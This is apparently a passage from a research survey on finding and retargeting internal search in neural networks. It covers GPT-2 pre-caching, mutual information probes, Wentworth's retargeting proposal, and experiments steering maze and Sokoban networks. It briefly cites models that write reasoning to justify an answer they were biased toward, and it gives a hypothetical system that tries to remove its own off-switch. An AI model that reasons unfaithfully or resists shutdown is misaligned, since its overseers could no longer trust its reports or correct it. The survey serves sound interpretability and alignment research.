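A gap of 0.12 means that the ordinary model gives the correct next token about 13% more probability on average than the myopic one. Removing all information from earlier tokens hurts prediction far more, so most of the useful information seems to be breadcrumbs. The third version could devote all its computation to the next token because another model supplied the information from earlier tokens. It improved on the ordinary GPT-2 by only 0.02, which suggests that the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy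 on the next token to help predict later ones.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap grew with size. They started from pretrained models instead of training from scratch, so the larger gap may partly reflect how poorly a pretrained model adapts to a change in the training method. All of these models are small by current standards, and we can't infer from the result how much pre-caching a much larger model does.

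Pre-caching is also different from planning. The sine network computes numbers for later use, but it never chooses an action because of where it will lead. Myopic training should also leave some planning intact. Anticipating "accountant" helps a model choose "an" immediately, so even a myopic model can learn to do it. The test therefore detects only computation that improves later predictions by making the current one worse, and it can miss other ways of looking ahead.

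Avoiding labels also has practical drawbacks. The main comparison requires training a model twice, and a small gap between the two results shows only that similar models can do well without pre-caching, so a particular model may still do some. The test with borrowed activations does apply to a particular model, but it still requires training another model of the same size.

### How far and how many branches

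Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, also avoid naming future words, but they work with finished models. They train a second network to compress a block of activations into one of a fixed number of codes, as if sorting the model's internal states into numbered bins. They then measure how much the code for one block reveals about the code for another:

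I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

The mutual information between two codes, A and B, is zero when they are unrelated. If each code has two equally common values and A always determines B, the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

One way to measure a model's planning horizon is to compare its state before it writes with its states at later and later tokens. In experiments using this method, the horizon depended on the task. When a task required planning further ahead, such as finding a path, the early state contained information about tokens beyond the next one. When only local grammar mattered, the information was mostly about the next token. Training models to predict several tokens at once slightly extended their planning horizon.

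They also tested for "branch awareness" and found that the models retain information about correct continuations they don't write. The amount depends on the task's difficulty and the model's quality.

This is the most direct attempt to look for alternatives without labels, but mutual information shares the main weakness of probes. Suppose a prompt describes a graph with two valid routes. Any good internal summary of the graph will contain information about both, even if the model never treats them as options. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't interpret mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Because the method averages over a whole dataset, it also can't show whether a model planned a particular answer.

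### Hidden search and written search

A language model can carry out a search in three ways. It can compare options within a single forward pass, which is one run through its layers to produce a token. It can spread hidden work over several passes, storing results at one token and using them at later tokens, as Claude seems to do when it writes rhymes. Or it can write out the options in a chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering.

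A small experiment compared how two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, chose among options with and without written reasoning. Each option consisted of a short list of digits and a position in that list, and the model had to choose the option with the largest digit at its position. In one condition, the model could reason in writing. In the other two, it had to answer with a single letter, and the instructions came either before or after the options. The model could evaluate each option as it read it if the instructions came first, but otherwise it had to evaluate them all in the final few tokens.

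GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo both did far better with written reasoning. GPT-3.5-turbo failed at both kinds of hidden search. GPT-4-turbo had some success when the instructions came first, but neither model could search from memory. This failure isn't clear evidence of a problem with search itself, because GPT-4-turbo was nearly as bad at looking up a single digit from memory. The experiment took a day and used untuned prompts, and newer models may well do better.

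The architecture is another reason to expect the difference. In one forward pass, the activations at each token go through each layer's weights only once. To evaluate five options in parallel at one token, a model would need five copies of the evaluating circuit in its weights. The Sokoban network avoids this because it applies the same weights at every square and on every tick. A language model can reuse its weights at different tokens, while reading the options or writing about them. The need for duplicate circuits makes hidden search within a single token hard to learn, though not impossible.

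A model can do hidden computation even on tokens with no useful content. In multiplication experiments, Wu and colleagues found evidence that pre-caching lets a model use filler tokens this way, much as the path-finding transformer stored partial routes at commas. So a model that writes no reasoning isn't necessarily limited to what it can compute in its final pass.

There is good evidence in a few cases that language models look ahead without writing it out, and some models represent more than one possible continuation. But none of these experiments has shown a language model predicting how well each of several hidden candidates would turn out and choosing the best. In a chain of thought, a model can list options, test them and reject the ones that fail, and anyone can read those steps.

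However, the written steps may not have determined the answer. *What's the Plan?* cites earlier work in which researchers biased models toward a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. Such a model must have had a candidate answer before it wrote the argument, so written steps that look like a search may only lead to a conclusion it had already reached. Changing one of the steps and letting the model continue would help show whether the steps determine the answer. If the answer stays the same however the steps are changed, something else probably determined it.

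## Retargeting a network's search

If a search process takes its target as an input, someone who can edit the network could in principle replace the target and leave the process alone. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, turned this idea into a proposal for making AI systems safe, which he calls "Just Retarget the Search". It has three steps:

1. Find the model's internal concept for whatever we want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions.
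2. Find the model's internal search process.
3. Rewire the search, or overwrite its input, so that it aims at that concept.

A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one it was trained on, which safety researchers call the inner alignment problem. Wentworth argues that retargeting eliminates this problem, because researchers would set the internal objective directly instead of hoping that training produces the right one. They would still have to choose a good objective, which is the outer alignment problem. He would not trust the basic version of retargeting with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that developers will need to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is only partly formed, so that a misaligned system doesn't emerge first.

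The proposal assumes Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes as the claim that many kinds of cognitive system will learn roughly the same high-level concepts. If the hypothesis is true, a capable model probably contains something close to the concept we need. The proposal also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process with a replaceable target.

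### Why training might produce general-purpose search

Wentworth's follow-up to the proposal defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. He wrote the follow-up because many readers had taken "search" to mean generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones, which would be far too slow for most real problems. His definition is looser than the ones used for Sokoban because it doesn't specify how the process finds the plan.

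Problem relaxation means solving an easier version of a problem, with most of its constraints removed, and using the answer to guide the full search. For example, a person planning a trip to the grocery store finds a free hour, picks a store near where they will be then, and leaves the exact route for later, instead of listing possible trips and comparing them. For a busy person, time is the tightest constraint, so considering time alone rules out most plans.

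The A\* algorithm can use relaxation to find its way through a maze. It scores each square n as

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the number of steps taken to reach the square and h is an estimate of the distance left, and it explores the squares with the lowest scores first. Ignoring the walls gives a simple estimate, the straight-line distance. If the exit is at (9, 9), a square at (3, 1) is √(6² + 8²) = 10 away. If the exit moves to (3, 5), the same formula gives 4, and the program doesn't have to learn anything new. (Computer scientists also call such estimates heuristics, although they guide a search instead of replacing one.) Wentworth expects most useful estimates to be like this one, in that they depend on the environment but work for many goals within it.

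He argues that training would find such a process partly because it would be compact. A program that uses fewer of a network's weights leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to reach one of them. When the training problems are varied, one component that handles many goals should need fewer weights than a separate component for each. Search also tends to break problems into smaller ones. Planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle includes planning one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and the same procedure can do both if it takes the destination as an input. A network could therefore benefit from a replaceable target even if its overall goal never changed.

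The experiments in earlier sections give this argument mixed support. The Sokoban network reuses its weights to extend routes, but its designers built that reuse into the architecture. A recursive search within one forward pass of a language model would need duplicate circuits, so it would lose the compactness. Small transformers also had trouble with larger graphs, which suggests that compactness may make a solution more likely without making it easy for training to find.

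### What finding the search leaves open

Suppose the warehouse robot that compares two aisles stores its destination as a list of numbers in one group of units. The investigator copies values from other runs into different groups of units. Changing the values in the destination group changes which route the robot chooses but not the network's predictions about each aisle. This suggests that the group supplies the target, and the investigator can learn this without knowing which numbers represent which door.

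To send the robot to the loading bay, however, the investigator has to know which numbers stand for the loading bay. The investigator could find them without decoding them, by trying different values until the robot goes to the right place or by copying the values from a run in which it was already going there. But both methods require someone to recognize success from the robot's behavior. This is easy for a loading bay but hard for "what the user intends", because a system that pursues the user's approval would behave the same way in most tests. Choosing a new target for the search therefore requires some knowledge of the network's content, even if finding the search does not.

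Wentworth acknowledges that the model may not have a ready-made concept to point to. He expects specifying the target to be more like writing it in the model's internal language, and guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values".

### One search or many parts

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to the post that retargeting is a useful baseline, but that the systems we care about probably won't contain a retargetable search. He considers expecting one to be a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by fairly weak arguments. He also thinks search is inefficient. A model that can perform 10^15 operations can't consider 10^100 plans. It might consider ten plans, or a million, but then the result depends mostly on which plans it generates, so changing how it chooses among them may not help much with a new goal.

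Wentworth answered that this treats search as brute force, and that methods such as relaxation avoid most of the computation. But both the generator and the selector have to respond to the new target. If the generator only proposes routes to doors, it will not produce a good route to a window, however the network ranks its proposals.

Shah and Wentworth turned out to have been imagining different systems. Shah had pictured a model that consists entirely of a search, with a world model and one fixed goal. He saw no reason for training to keep such a search general when shortcuts specific to its one goal would make it faster. Wentworth had pictured a system that calls a search subroutine on many different problems. Shah asked what retargeting would change in that system, since some other part of it decides what to search for and would keep supplying new targets.

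Wentworth answered that only the outermost call should be changed. In the driving example, this means replacing Seattle as the destination and letting the search choose Sacramento or any other stop along the new route. Shah accepted that a trained model could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did. He still expected real systems to be closely adapted to their training domains, with search playing a minor role.

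Finding a search subroutine does not reveal what the whole system pursues. Overwriting the subroutine's target might change only a means to some larger goal, and the rest of the system could work around the change. A commenter on the post *Trying to isolate objectives* gives the example of someone who wants a banana as part of a larger plan. Rewiring the neurons that represent the banana might not change what the person ultimately wants. The causal test for agents has a way to separate means from ends, but it requires a list of the variables that the agent might care about.

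Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether one could retarget an adult human, given complete knowledge of the brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth thought so, because people can take on almost any task. He cited jobs a colleague had handled, such as finding housing for 13 people on two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. He added that most people rely on habit most of the time, and that someone whose search had a single fixed target would be very unlike a normal human. His examples show that people can adopt new goals when asked while keeping all their other motives, but not that the brain has an outermost target that a surgeon could overwrite.

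### When interpretability is incomplete

The proposal requires interpretability tools to find both the search and the target concept, and Shah objected that it gives little benefit if they find only part of this. He contrasted it with debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. A debater that can show only which of its opponent's neurons are active could still point out that the opponent seems to be thinking about making pathogens, whereas retargeting can't use such partial information. Wentworth agreed that the main points in dispute were this objection and whether a retargetable search exists.

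Another commenter suggested that detection would be valuable even without retargeting. If developers could find a model's search and read its target, they could restart training with different settings until they got a target they wanted. They would not have to edit the search, but they would still have to read its target. This process is also risky because it favors models whose targets the detector misreads as good, as well as models that are safe.

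### Shortcuts that serve one goal

Mark Xu objected that the most effective systems are probably not very retargetable. His example is the chess engine Stockfish, which combines a search with specialized methods for judging whether a move is likely to win. If someone wanted it to maximize its number of pawns instead, the search would still run, but those methods would no longer help. The engine's table of solved endgames would also be useless, because it only records how to win.

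The maze example shows why training might favor such methods. A table of the exact number of steps from every square to the exit at (9, 9) is a better guide than straight-line distance because it accounts for the walls. If the exit never moves during training, the network gains from learning this table. But the table is wrong once the exit moves, while straight-line distance can be recalculated for the new exit.

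Xu thinks the difference in speed can be enormous, and compares quicksort, a standard sorting method, with shuffling a list at random until it is in order. For ten different items, random shuffling takes about 3.6 million attempts on average, while quicksort needs around 25 comparisons. But quicksort is retargetable, since changing its comparison rule makes it sort by date instead of price, just as fast. It exploits the structure of sorting, which all these goals share, so it fits Wentworth's account at least as well as Xu's, and the endgame table is a better example for Xu.

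Wentworth accepted that specialized systems will often be faster, but replied that the greatest risks come from systems general enough to handle many tasks. Xu answered that even general systems are much better at some tasks than others. People can do almost anything, yet they are far better at pursuing status than they would be at building large iron cubes. They also build specialized tools, and a general AI system would presumably do the same. A system redirected toward human values might have no tools for predicting how its actions affect those values, and so lose out to systems that kept their original goals. Another commenter was less worried, because developers with good enough tools could retarget all the relevant systems, and pursuing the right goal inefficiently might be enough.

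How serious the problem is depends partly on competition and partly on how varied the training was. Compared with a chess engine, which has only one goal, a model trained on thousands of tasks has less to gain from shortcuts that serve just one of them. It may still be much better at the goals it practiced than at others.

### A concept too vague to aim at

Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the target could be a poor one. A network learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. Suppose a model forms its concept of what users want from ordinary requests for recipes, travel plans and computer code. The concept may be accurate for those requests but leave open whether a user wants to hear an unwelcome truth, or what they would want after thinking for another year. A search aimed at this concept would behave well at first, but the concept could change in several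 ways as the model learned more, and the original edit would not determine which.

Search makes a vague concept more dangerous, because it selects whatever scores highest, and some of the highest scores may come from unusual cases where the concept is unreliable. One response is to include the target in training from the start, so that training pushes the model to represent it more precisely. But then developers need a good specification of the target before training, which the model's own concept was supposed to provide.

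### Steering a mouse through a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried something close to the proposal's third step on a small scale in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained by reward to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. In all 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

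The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to these two places split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would, using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the split to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one goal, and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

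About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that covers the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of the channels and found 11 with high values near the cheese. To test these 11 channels, they copied the channels' activations from one maze to another. This changed the mouse's preferred move at the split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% should have been zero if the channels carried only the location of the cheese, so they also carry something else.

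In the main experiment, the researchers changed a single activation out of 32,768. They set one value in channel 55 to 5.5, a strength they had tuned by hand, and the mouse often walked toward the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and calculated

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

where p₁ to p_t are the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path to that square. If a path has three moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, the product is 0.27 and P is about 0.65.

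In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average P of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These figures are not success rates. If the mouse had a 0.647 probability of making the right move at every step, it would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time. It would arrive more often than that, because it can recover from a wrong move.

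The steering worked less well in larger mazes and for squares farther from the path to the top-right corner. When the researchers copied activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. The edits still made the mouse more likely to reach distant squares than it was with the unedited network. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they didn't find. For Wentworth's proposal, this means an edit can look successful while part of the old target still influences the network's behavior.

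The researchers also tried to change how strongly the network pursued each goal. They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with cheese in the maze and without it. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. Neither vector could therefore both strengthen and weaken a goal. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which suggests that it removes information about where the cheese is.

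### Search or heuristics in the maze

The edit to channel 55 in effect gives the network a false location for the cheese. A search would respond to this, but so would a heuristic such as "at a fork, take the branch that points toward the cheese". The experiment therefore can't show whether the researchers redirected a search.

The mouse's apparent sensitivity to straight-line distance is some evidence for heuristics, because an ideal planner would consider only the number of steps. But the effect is small, since leaving that distance out of the statistical model lowered its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. In nine of 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, the mouse was clearly less likely to go to the cheese when the straight-line distance from the split was greater. An A\*-like search guided by straight-line distance might also favor squares that look close if it ran out of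 time.

A better test would use mazes in which the false cheese lies to the right of a fork but the only route to it goes left. A network that follows the direction of the cheese would go right, while one that computes the route would go left. The experimenter could then keep the edit the same, move a wall so that the route goes right, and check whether the mouse goes right too.

A network could pass this test without searching. It could fill in dead ends one by one until a single corridor remained, without proposing or comparing routes. The mazes in the experiment also have no loops, so there is only one direct route to any given target. In mazes with loops, researchers could look for two partial routes in the layers after the cheese channels, block one, and see whether the network takes the other.

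Wentworth's proposal also requires a search that accepts different kinds of goal, but all the edits to the cheese channels specify places. One test would be to make the same machinery search for "the nearest dead end" without specifying its location. Later interventions on other networks rerouted boxes in Sokoban and changed the planned rhyme in a poem, but they changed the plan rather than the goal behind it. It would be closer to retargeting to edit the channels that mark the target squares in Sokoban and check whether the network builds a new route by itself.

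### Finding an objective by its role

In *High-Level Interpretability*, Colognese and Jose (2023) propose looking for a network's objective by examining how the network uses it. They define an objective as the criterion that an agent's internal action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to its target outcome. Examples are a chess engine's function for evaluating positions and a thermostat's stored ideal temperature. The definition covers both search and heuristics, so it could be useful even if Shah is right that few systems search.

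Under one proposal, an objective must contain information about the target outcome. In a changing environment, it will usually also include facts about the present situation. For example, a system trying to remove its own off-switch needs to know where the switch is and what guards it. The action-selection mechanism must also use this information.

Colognese and Jose tested these ideas with probes on maze networks of the same design as the one Mini and colleagues studied. The probes could read the cheese's location more easily from the middle and later layers of a network trained to find cheese than from those of an untrained network or one trained to go to the top-right corner. They then added a red gem to the maze. In the later layers of the cheese-seeking network, the probes could read the locations of the cheese and the mouse, but they did about as badly on the gem as they did in an untrained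 network. Colognese and Jose describe this work as exploratory.

The test can separate information that matters for the task from information that doesn't, but it can't separate an objective from the rest of a world model. The mouse's location was as relevant to the probes as the cheese's, although it isn't a goal, because the network needs the mouse's location to move it. A system built to protect its off-switch would also need the switch's location. Colognese and Jose acknowledge this problem. Finding the action-selection mechanism first would narrow the candidates, but they have no method for finding it and assume that it is in the middle or later layers. They also had to choose the cheese, the gem and the mouse as candidates in advance.

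In their original post, Colognese and Jose treated a probe's accuracy as a proxy for mutual information, and a commenter pointed out that this was wrong. The network computes every later layer from the input image, so no layer can contain more information about the cheese than the image does. Probes measure how easily a small classifier can use that information. Colognese and Jose added the correction to their post.

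*Trying to isolate objectives* describes an attempt to locate a network's objective without naming candidate objectives. The researcher trained a network on one reward until it knew its environment well, then trained it on a different reward in the same environment. Because the network already understood the environment, the second round might mainly change its objective, and the weights that changed would show where the objective was. But the second round also changed how the network acted, which hid any weight changes specific to the objective.

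The researcher then subtracted the second round's changes from the original network, hoping to make it avoid the second reward. After a little retraining to restore its abilities, the network showed no tendency to avoid that reward. It might help to train copies of the network on many unrelated rewards and average the changes, so that changes unrelated to the objective partly cancel out. The post also considers that a small network may have no single objective to isolate, only heuristics that become active in different contexts. The maze network, with its two goals, fits that description fairly well.

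A commenter on the post suggested studying tasks that are hard to do well without search and that allow the objective to vary, such as chess with different rules. Such tasks could also test retargeting. Researchers could train one network to play for checkmate in some games and to keep as many pawns as possible in others, then take the activations that differ between the two kinds of game and copy them from one kind into the other. If the network switched goals and played about as well as when it received the new goal normally, its search would be retargetable at least between goals it had practiced. Repeating the test with a goal left out of training would measure how much worse the network plays when its shortcuts no longer apply.

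## How much content each method assumes, and how it can err

Detecting a search requires less knowledge of a network's content than retargeting it, but most methods still require some knowledge of the task. The table lists the methods roughly in order of how much content they assume, from least to most.

| Method | What the investigator supplies | What a positive result shows | Likeliest false positive | Likeliest false negative |
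|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time before acting | A measure of success | More computation improves the answer | Heuristics that need time to settle | Planning that finishes in one pass |
| Myopic training | Nothing beyond the training text | Earlier computation serves later predictions | Stored facts with no plan | A plan that also helps the next token |
| Mutual information | Which tokens to compare | Early states carry information about later ones | A good summary of the prompt | A plan that the compressed codes miss |
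| Matching a known algorithm | A candidate algorithm | The network's computation fits it | Another algorithm with the same traces | Search by some other algorithm |
| Causal test for agents | Environment variables | The policy adapts to new consequences | Trial-and-error learning | A planner with a frozen policy |
| Goal-directedness score | A utility function, or the variables it may depend on | A goal predicts the behavior | A fixed rule that serves the goal | A goal that depends on an omitted variable |
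| World-model extraction | States, actions and goals | The choices imply the environment's rules | Imitation of a planner | A planner that fails at long goals |
| Patching in chess | Best moves and altered boards | A future move's square affects the present move | A heuristic that uses the same square | Information stored on other squares |
| Probes and edits in Sokoban | Future actions | The network stores a plan and uses it | A correlated fact about the board | A plan in a code the probe can't read |
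| Planned-word features | The future word | A later word shapes earlier ones | A feature that promotes both words directly | A plan with no matching feature |
| Reading channels and weights | A label for each channel | How the network builds and selects plans | A label that fits only loosely | A mechanism spread over unlabeled parts |

The order is rough because the methods assume different kinds of knowledge, some about the environment and some about where a network stores information.

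The strongest findings so far come from the lower rows, where researchers used task labels. Nainani and colleagues call the chess and Sokoban studies "task-specific and horizon-bound". "Horizon-bound" fits chess better, because the Sokoban probes predicted the next push on a square however far off it was. Labels help because they make a claim easy to refute. If a probe predicts that a box will go left and the box goes right, the probe was wrong. A rise in mutual information provides no such prediction, so it is harder to know what would count against a claim based on it. Tests that need little content may be more useful for deciding where to look. For example, the effect of thinking time gave researchers a reason to examine the inside of the Sokoban network years before anyone had read its plan.

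### When the probe learns the task

A probe with enough capacity can learn to compute an answer that the network never worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this danger. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might have tag 17 in every sentence. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so a probe can only learn them by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They define

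selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A selective probe does well on the real task and badly on the control.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes score equally well on the real task, but the one with a large hidden layer can memorize almost anything. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

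Jenner and colleagues' chess probe easily passed the other common control, a comparison with an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang show that this comparison can also mislead, by making a trained layer seem to have learned almost nothing. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's basic word representations, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Individual words were harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe probably relied more on what the layer had learned from context.

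*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so pure memorization is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes were substantially less accurate on a control task with a random model than with a trained one. A low selectivity score may therefore reflect the network's representations as well as the power of the probe.

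High selectivity also doesn't rule out that the probe is reading a correlated fact. In the toy example of the robot leaving a room, a probe that reads only floor color would still be highly selective, because it would do little better than chance if each room had a random label.

Testing a planning probe where no plan is expected also helps. *Where's the Plan?* did this with general text. The probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens they were not clearly better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. This makes it less likely that the rhyme probes were detecting something present in all text, though it can't show that the models use what the probes found.

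### Cases where search was likely

Researchers usually look for search where they expect to find it. Jenner and colleagues kept only about one in 40 of their initial chess puzzles. NicholasKees and janus recommend training networks on "searchy" data such as mazes and chess games. Choosing cases this way is sensible when trying to find a mechanism, but it gives poor evidence of how common that mechanism is.

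Testing on selected positions can also make a detector look more reliable than it would be elsewhere. Suppose a test detects look-ahead in 90% of the positions where a network uses it and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. If the network looks ahead in 80% of the selected positions, about 97% of the positive results are correct. If it looks ahead in only 5% of ordinary positions, about 32% are correct.

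Sandmann and colleagues point out that neither their own filter nor the earlier one selected positions for the look-ahead mechanism. Both filters used only the networks' outputs, so they did not build in the effects of patching a particular square. This is a fair defense of the claim that Leela sometimes looks ahead. Estimating how often it does would require running the same interventions on positions from ordinary games, including dull ones where a heuristic should be enough.

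### Many heuristics at once

A large set of shortcuts can also produce results that look like an algorithm's. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They focused on Llama3-8B, which represents every number up to 1,000 as a single token and so cannot simply work digit by digit.

They first used activation patching to find which parts of the model mattered. When they replaced the activations of all other parts with averages, the remaining circuit kept 96% of the model's performance on their measure. A few attention heads carried the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where later layers produced the answer. From layer 16 onward, a probe could read the answer there. From these results alone, someone might reasonably suspect that the model uses a general procedure for subtraction.

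The individual neurons suggested instead that the model reached its answer by combining many small contributions. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to get most answers right, and many responded to simple patterns. One was most active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to a property of one operand, such as whether it was even. No single neuron determined the answer, but together they favored 158. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to such patterns.

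To test the account, Nikankin and colleagues removed one type of neuron at a time. Accuracy had averaged 95%, and it fell by 29 points on prompts that fit the pattern and by less on prompts that didn't. In another test, they removed neurons associated with the patterns in each prompt. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons associated with other patterns. They examined earlier versions of one of the models, Pythia-6.9B, and found no sign that the model had first used a different method.

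The account explains the model's successes better than its failures. On average, prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, and the total push toward the correct answer was only slightly weaker on the wrong ones. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that people chose the categories, and that a model splitting numbers into digits might work differently. The distinction between heuristics and an algorithm isn't sharp. If one group of neurons narrowed the answer to the 150s and another to numbers ending in 8, together they would amount to a short procedure for finding 158.

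The arithmetic ablations suggest a test for planning claims, even though arithmetic isn't planning. Removing a step from a general algorithm should hurt performance wherever the algorithm needs that step, while removing a heuristic should mostly affect the cases that fit its pattern. By this standard, the evidence from chess is mixed, because the head that carries information back from the third move matters most in sacrifices. The evidence from Sokoban is better, because strengthening one set of kernels let the network solve mazes much larger than any it had trained on, which we wouldn't expect from a collection of memorized patterns.

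### The lookup table

The most extreme alternative to search is to store every answer in advance. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test this way. Its programmers write down every possible conversation of that length in which one side responds sensibly. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line.

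Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" although its behavior is flawless, so whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He considers the objection that the list would be impossibly long. If an hour holds 100 sentences, each chosen from 10^15 meaningful ones, the list would need 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible.

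McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disagrees about intelligence. An automatic procedure could in principle optimize a computer model of a mind into a lookup table, and he sees no reason to deny the table whatever mental states the original had. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's intelligence should be judged by its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes.

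The argument is stronger for search than for intelligence, because the definitions of search refer to a process. A program that looks up chess moves in a table compares no lines of play, even if whoever compiled the table compared thousands. (Block calls his machine a string-searcher, but it searches for a matching text and never evaluates where the conversation might lead.) Such a table could produce any finite set of behavior, so behavior alone can't prove that a system searches.

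In practice, a network is too small to store a plain lookup table. In a Sokoban room with 40 open squares, there are about 300 billion ways to place four boxes, four targets and the player, even with the walls fixed, and the network has only 1.3 million weights. But it could still be using heuristics, since one rule can cover millions of positions.

Structural evidence can help distinguish search from a lookup table, which has no half-finished plan for an experimenter to edit. When researchers wrote unfinished routes into the Sokoban network's memory, the network completed them. The researchers also traced extending routes and selecting among them to different weights. Heuristics could still take part in each step, but this evidence shows that the steps exist and depend on one another, which no record of the network's moves could establish.

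### Whether "search" is a usable category

All this assumes that researchers know what they are looking for, which NicholasKees and janus doubt. Standard search algorithms generate candidate solutions and score them, but people often search in other ways. For example, if half of the 1,024 routes across a city use a bridge, someone who learns that the bridge is closed can eliminate 512 routes without considering any of them individually. A chess player who looks for threats narrows the options in a similar way, because every good plan has to deal with those threats. A researcher who expects to find complete candidate solutions inside a network that searches this way will miss the search.

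They also warn that an experiment often tests a narrower claim than the one that interests the researchers. For example, researchers may want to know whether a network proposes candidates, but test only whether it proposes them in a form that a linear probe can read. A negative result is then only weak evidence that the network doesn't propose candidates. A positive result may come from a correlated feature, as when a probe for "king safety" in a chess network detects the number of pieces on the board.

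A later attempt to define search compared three very different methods. The first generates random options and keeps the best, the second repeatedly adjusts a single option, and the third starts with all the options and discards half at a time. A definition wide enough to cover all three also covers almost any process that turns one set of possibilities into another until an action remains. Even a thermostat could qualify, since it chooses between "up" and "down". The writer judged this definition useless for examining a network and proposed looking for smaller steps, such as generating options, eliminating them, comparing them, or merging several into one.

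The later work on Sokoban supports both the warning and the proposal. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested for a predicted value attached to each plan, which was too narrow a test to detect the competing route fragments that the network turned out to use. The network generates, merges and eliminates options, and compares them by signal strength. Researchers can agree on these smaller steps without settling whether together they count as search.

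The same approach gives a less complete picture of chess, with evidence that Leela generates options but very little that it compares them. NicholasKees and janus expected transformers to find candidate answers early and refine them in later layers. In the forgotten puzzles, a good answer did appear early, but later layers replaced it with a worse one.

Smaller steps are easier to identify, but each is weaker evidence. The steps also need to connect, so that the network compares the options it generates and the comparison determines what it does. The Sokoban network meets this standard much better than Leela does. The category seems usable as long as researchers report which connections they have tested.

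### Planting an algorithm to find

To measure how often a detector is wrong, researchers need networks whose algorithms they already know. Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformers, can supply them, but most of the weights in these transformers are zero. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that results on such networks may not carry over to naturally trained ones.

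In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built a more realistic set of 86 transformers with known circuits. They trained each network so that swapping an activation in a chosen component has the same effect as swapping the corresponding variable in a known program. A network trained only this way could still do part of the work in components with no assigned role, so they also penalized it whenever swapping an activation in one of those components changed the output.

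They used 16 of the networks to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons had shown no significant difference between the two, but they relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, so knowing the correct circuits changed the result. Planting a circuit can also bias the comparison. The training left the networks with very small gradients, which may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly.

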